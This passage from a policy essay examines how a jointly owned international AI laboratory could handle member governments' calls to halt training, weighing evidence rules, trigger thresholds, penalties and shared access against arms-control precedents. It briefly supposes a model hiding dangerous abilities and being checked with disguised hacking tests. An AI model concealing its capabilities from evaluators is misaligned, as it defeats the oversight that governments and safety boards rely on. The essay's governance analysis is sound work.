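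Whether governments would accept a halt that applies to everyone is a harder question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company would lose by slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. A report by the research organisation RAND models the choice countries face as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risks of the technology, and suggests that the incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

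*The Selfish Moratorium* summarises a game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), which finds that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a country's own interests better than racing. The models' conclusions depend on how much danger each government is assumed to see, and governments disagree about how much there is.

Those disagreements could help a joint laboratory tell honest warnings from strategic ones. A government that believes the model is hiding dangerous abilities should be willing to stop similar work at home, while one that only wants to slow the laboratory will resist. This signal is imperfect because the fault might exist only in the joint model, in which case an honest government could reasonably object to halting its own companies.

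### Remedies with and without a precedent

**Evidence requirements** have the best precedent, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* places duties on the accuser. Similar duties would stop a member from halting a run on a hunch. They would do little in the scenario, because the trailing government can cite the laboratory's own test results, which are real whatever the government's motive. If the government also had to name a result that would satisfy it, and named a pass on the disguised hacking tests, prolonging the halt after the model passed would be awkward.

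The members could also agree beforehand on what would trigger a halt. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a different problem, the military use of AI research. Vetoes would apply only above predefined thresholds, and a group would make the decisions, which could be appealed. Nobody has tried this in a laboratory owned by rival states, and, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, setting the thresholds would still involve a tradeoff between false halts and missed ones.

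**Limits on repeats** have an untested precedent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let the council of its enforcement body, the CTBTO, penalise a state that abuses the right to request inspections. The council could suspend that right for a time, or the state's right to sit on the council. The treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the US, have not done so, and nobody knows whether a council would impose such a penalty on a powerful member. A joint laboratory could copy the rule but should let a suspended member keep reporting dangers to the safety board, since its next warning might be true.

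**Halts that bind outside programmes** have only a partial precedent. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. This shows that competing scientists can stop together for some months, but they did not have billions of dollars of equipment standing idle and were not acting for rival governments.

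*The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan for a universal AI halt on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, with international checks and monitoring built into the chips. Much of this doesn't exist yet, and many governments may lack the legal power to stop their own companies. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed forty instruments for provisions on halting AI and found none in several of them, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment by six companies in 2026. If a government did order a halt, a company might move the work to another country.

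A narrower version might be achievable, in which a member that called for a halt would have to stop comparable training runs on its own territory while the joint run was halted. Bostrom and colleagues offer some support for this with an imagined case in which five nations vote on a project to cool the climate. One nation wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and they suggest that it may be unfair to let it take part. It seems equally unfair for a government to halt its partners' work while its own companies continue. No existing treaty contains this rule for AI, and inspectors would have to check that the companies had stopped.

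**Compensation** is mostly an idea. The closest precedent is a chemical weapons rule that an abusive accuser may have to bear some of the cost of an inspection, but nobody has ever applied it. A laboratory could also fine members for strategic halts, but a fine large enough to deter them would also discourage honest members from calling a halt. If a halt is worth $50 million to the member that calls it and the council can prove bad faith one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. An honest government with a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly found guilty would expect to lose more than $25 million by giving a warning.

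Giving trailing members a larger stake in the joint model may work better. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a theoretical paper on competition between states, examines when the leaders of a technology race would share some of their discoveries with those behind to give them less reason to compete. A joint laboratory could promise the trailing government's companies early access to each finished model, so that every day of a halt would delay their products too. The partners would have to trust those companies with the technology, and the companies would have a new reason to keep quiet about a danger.
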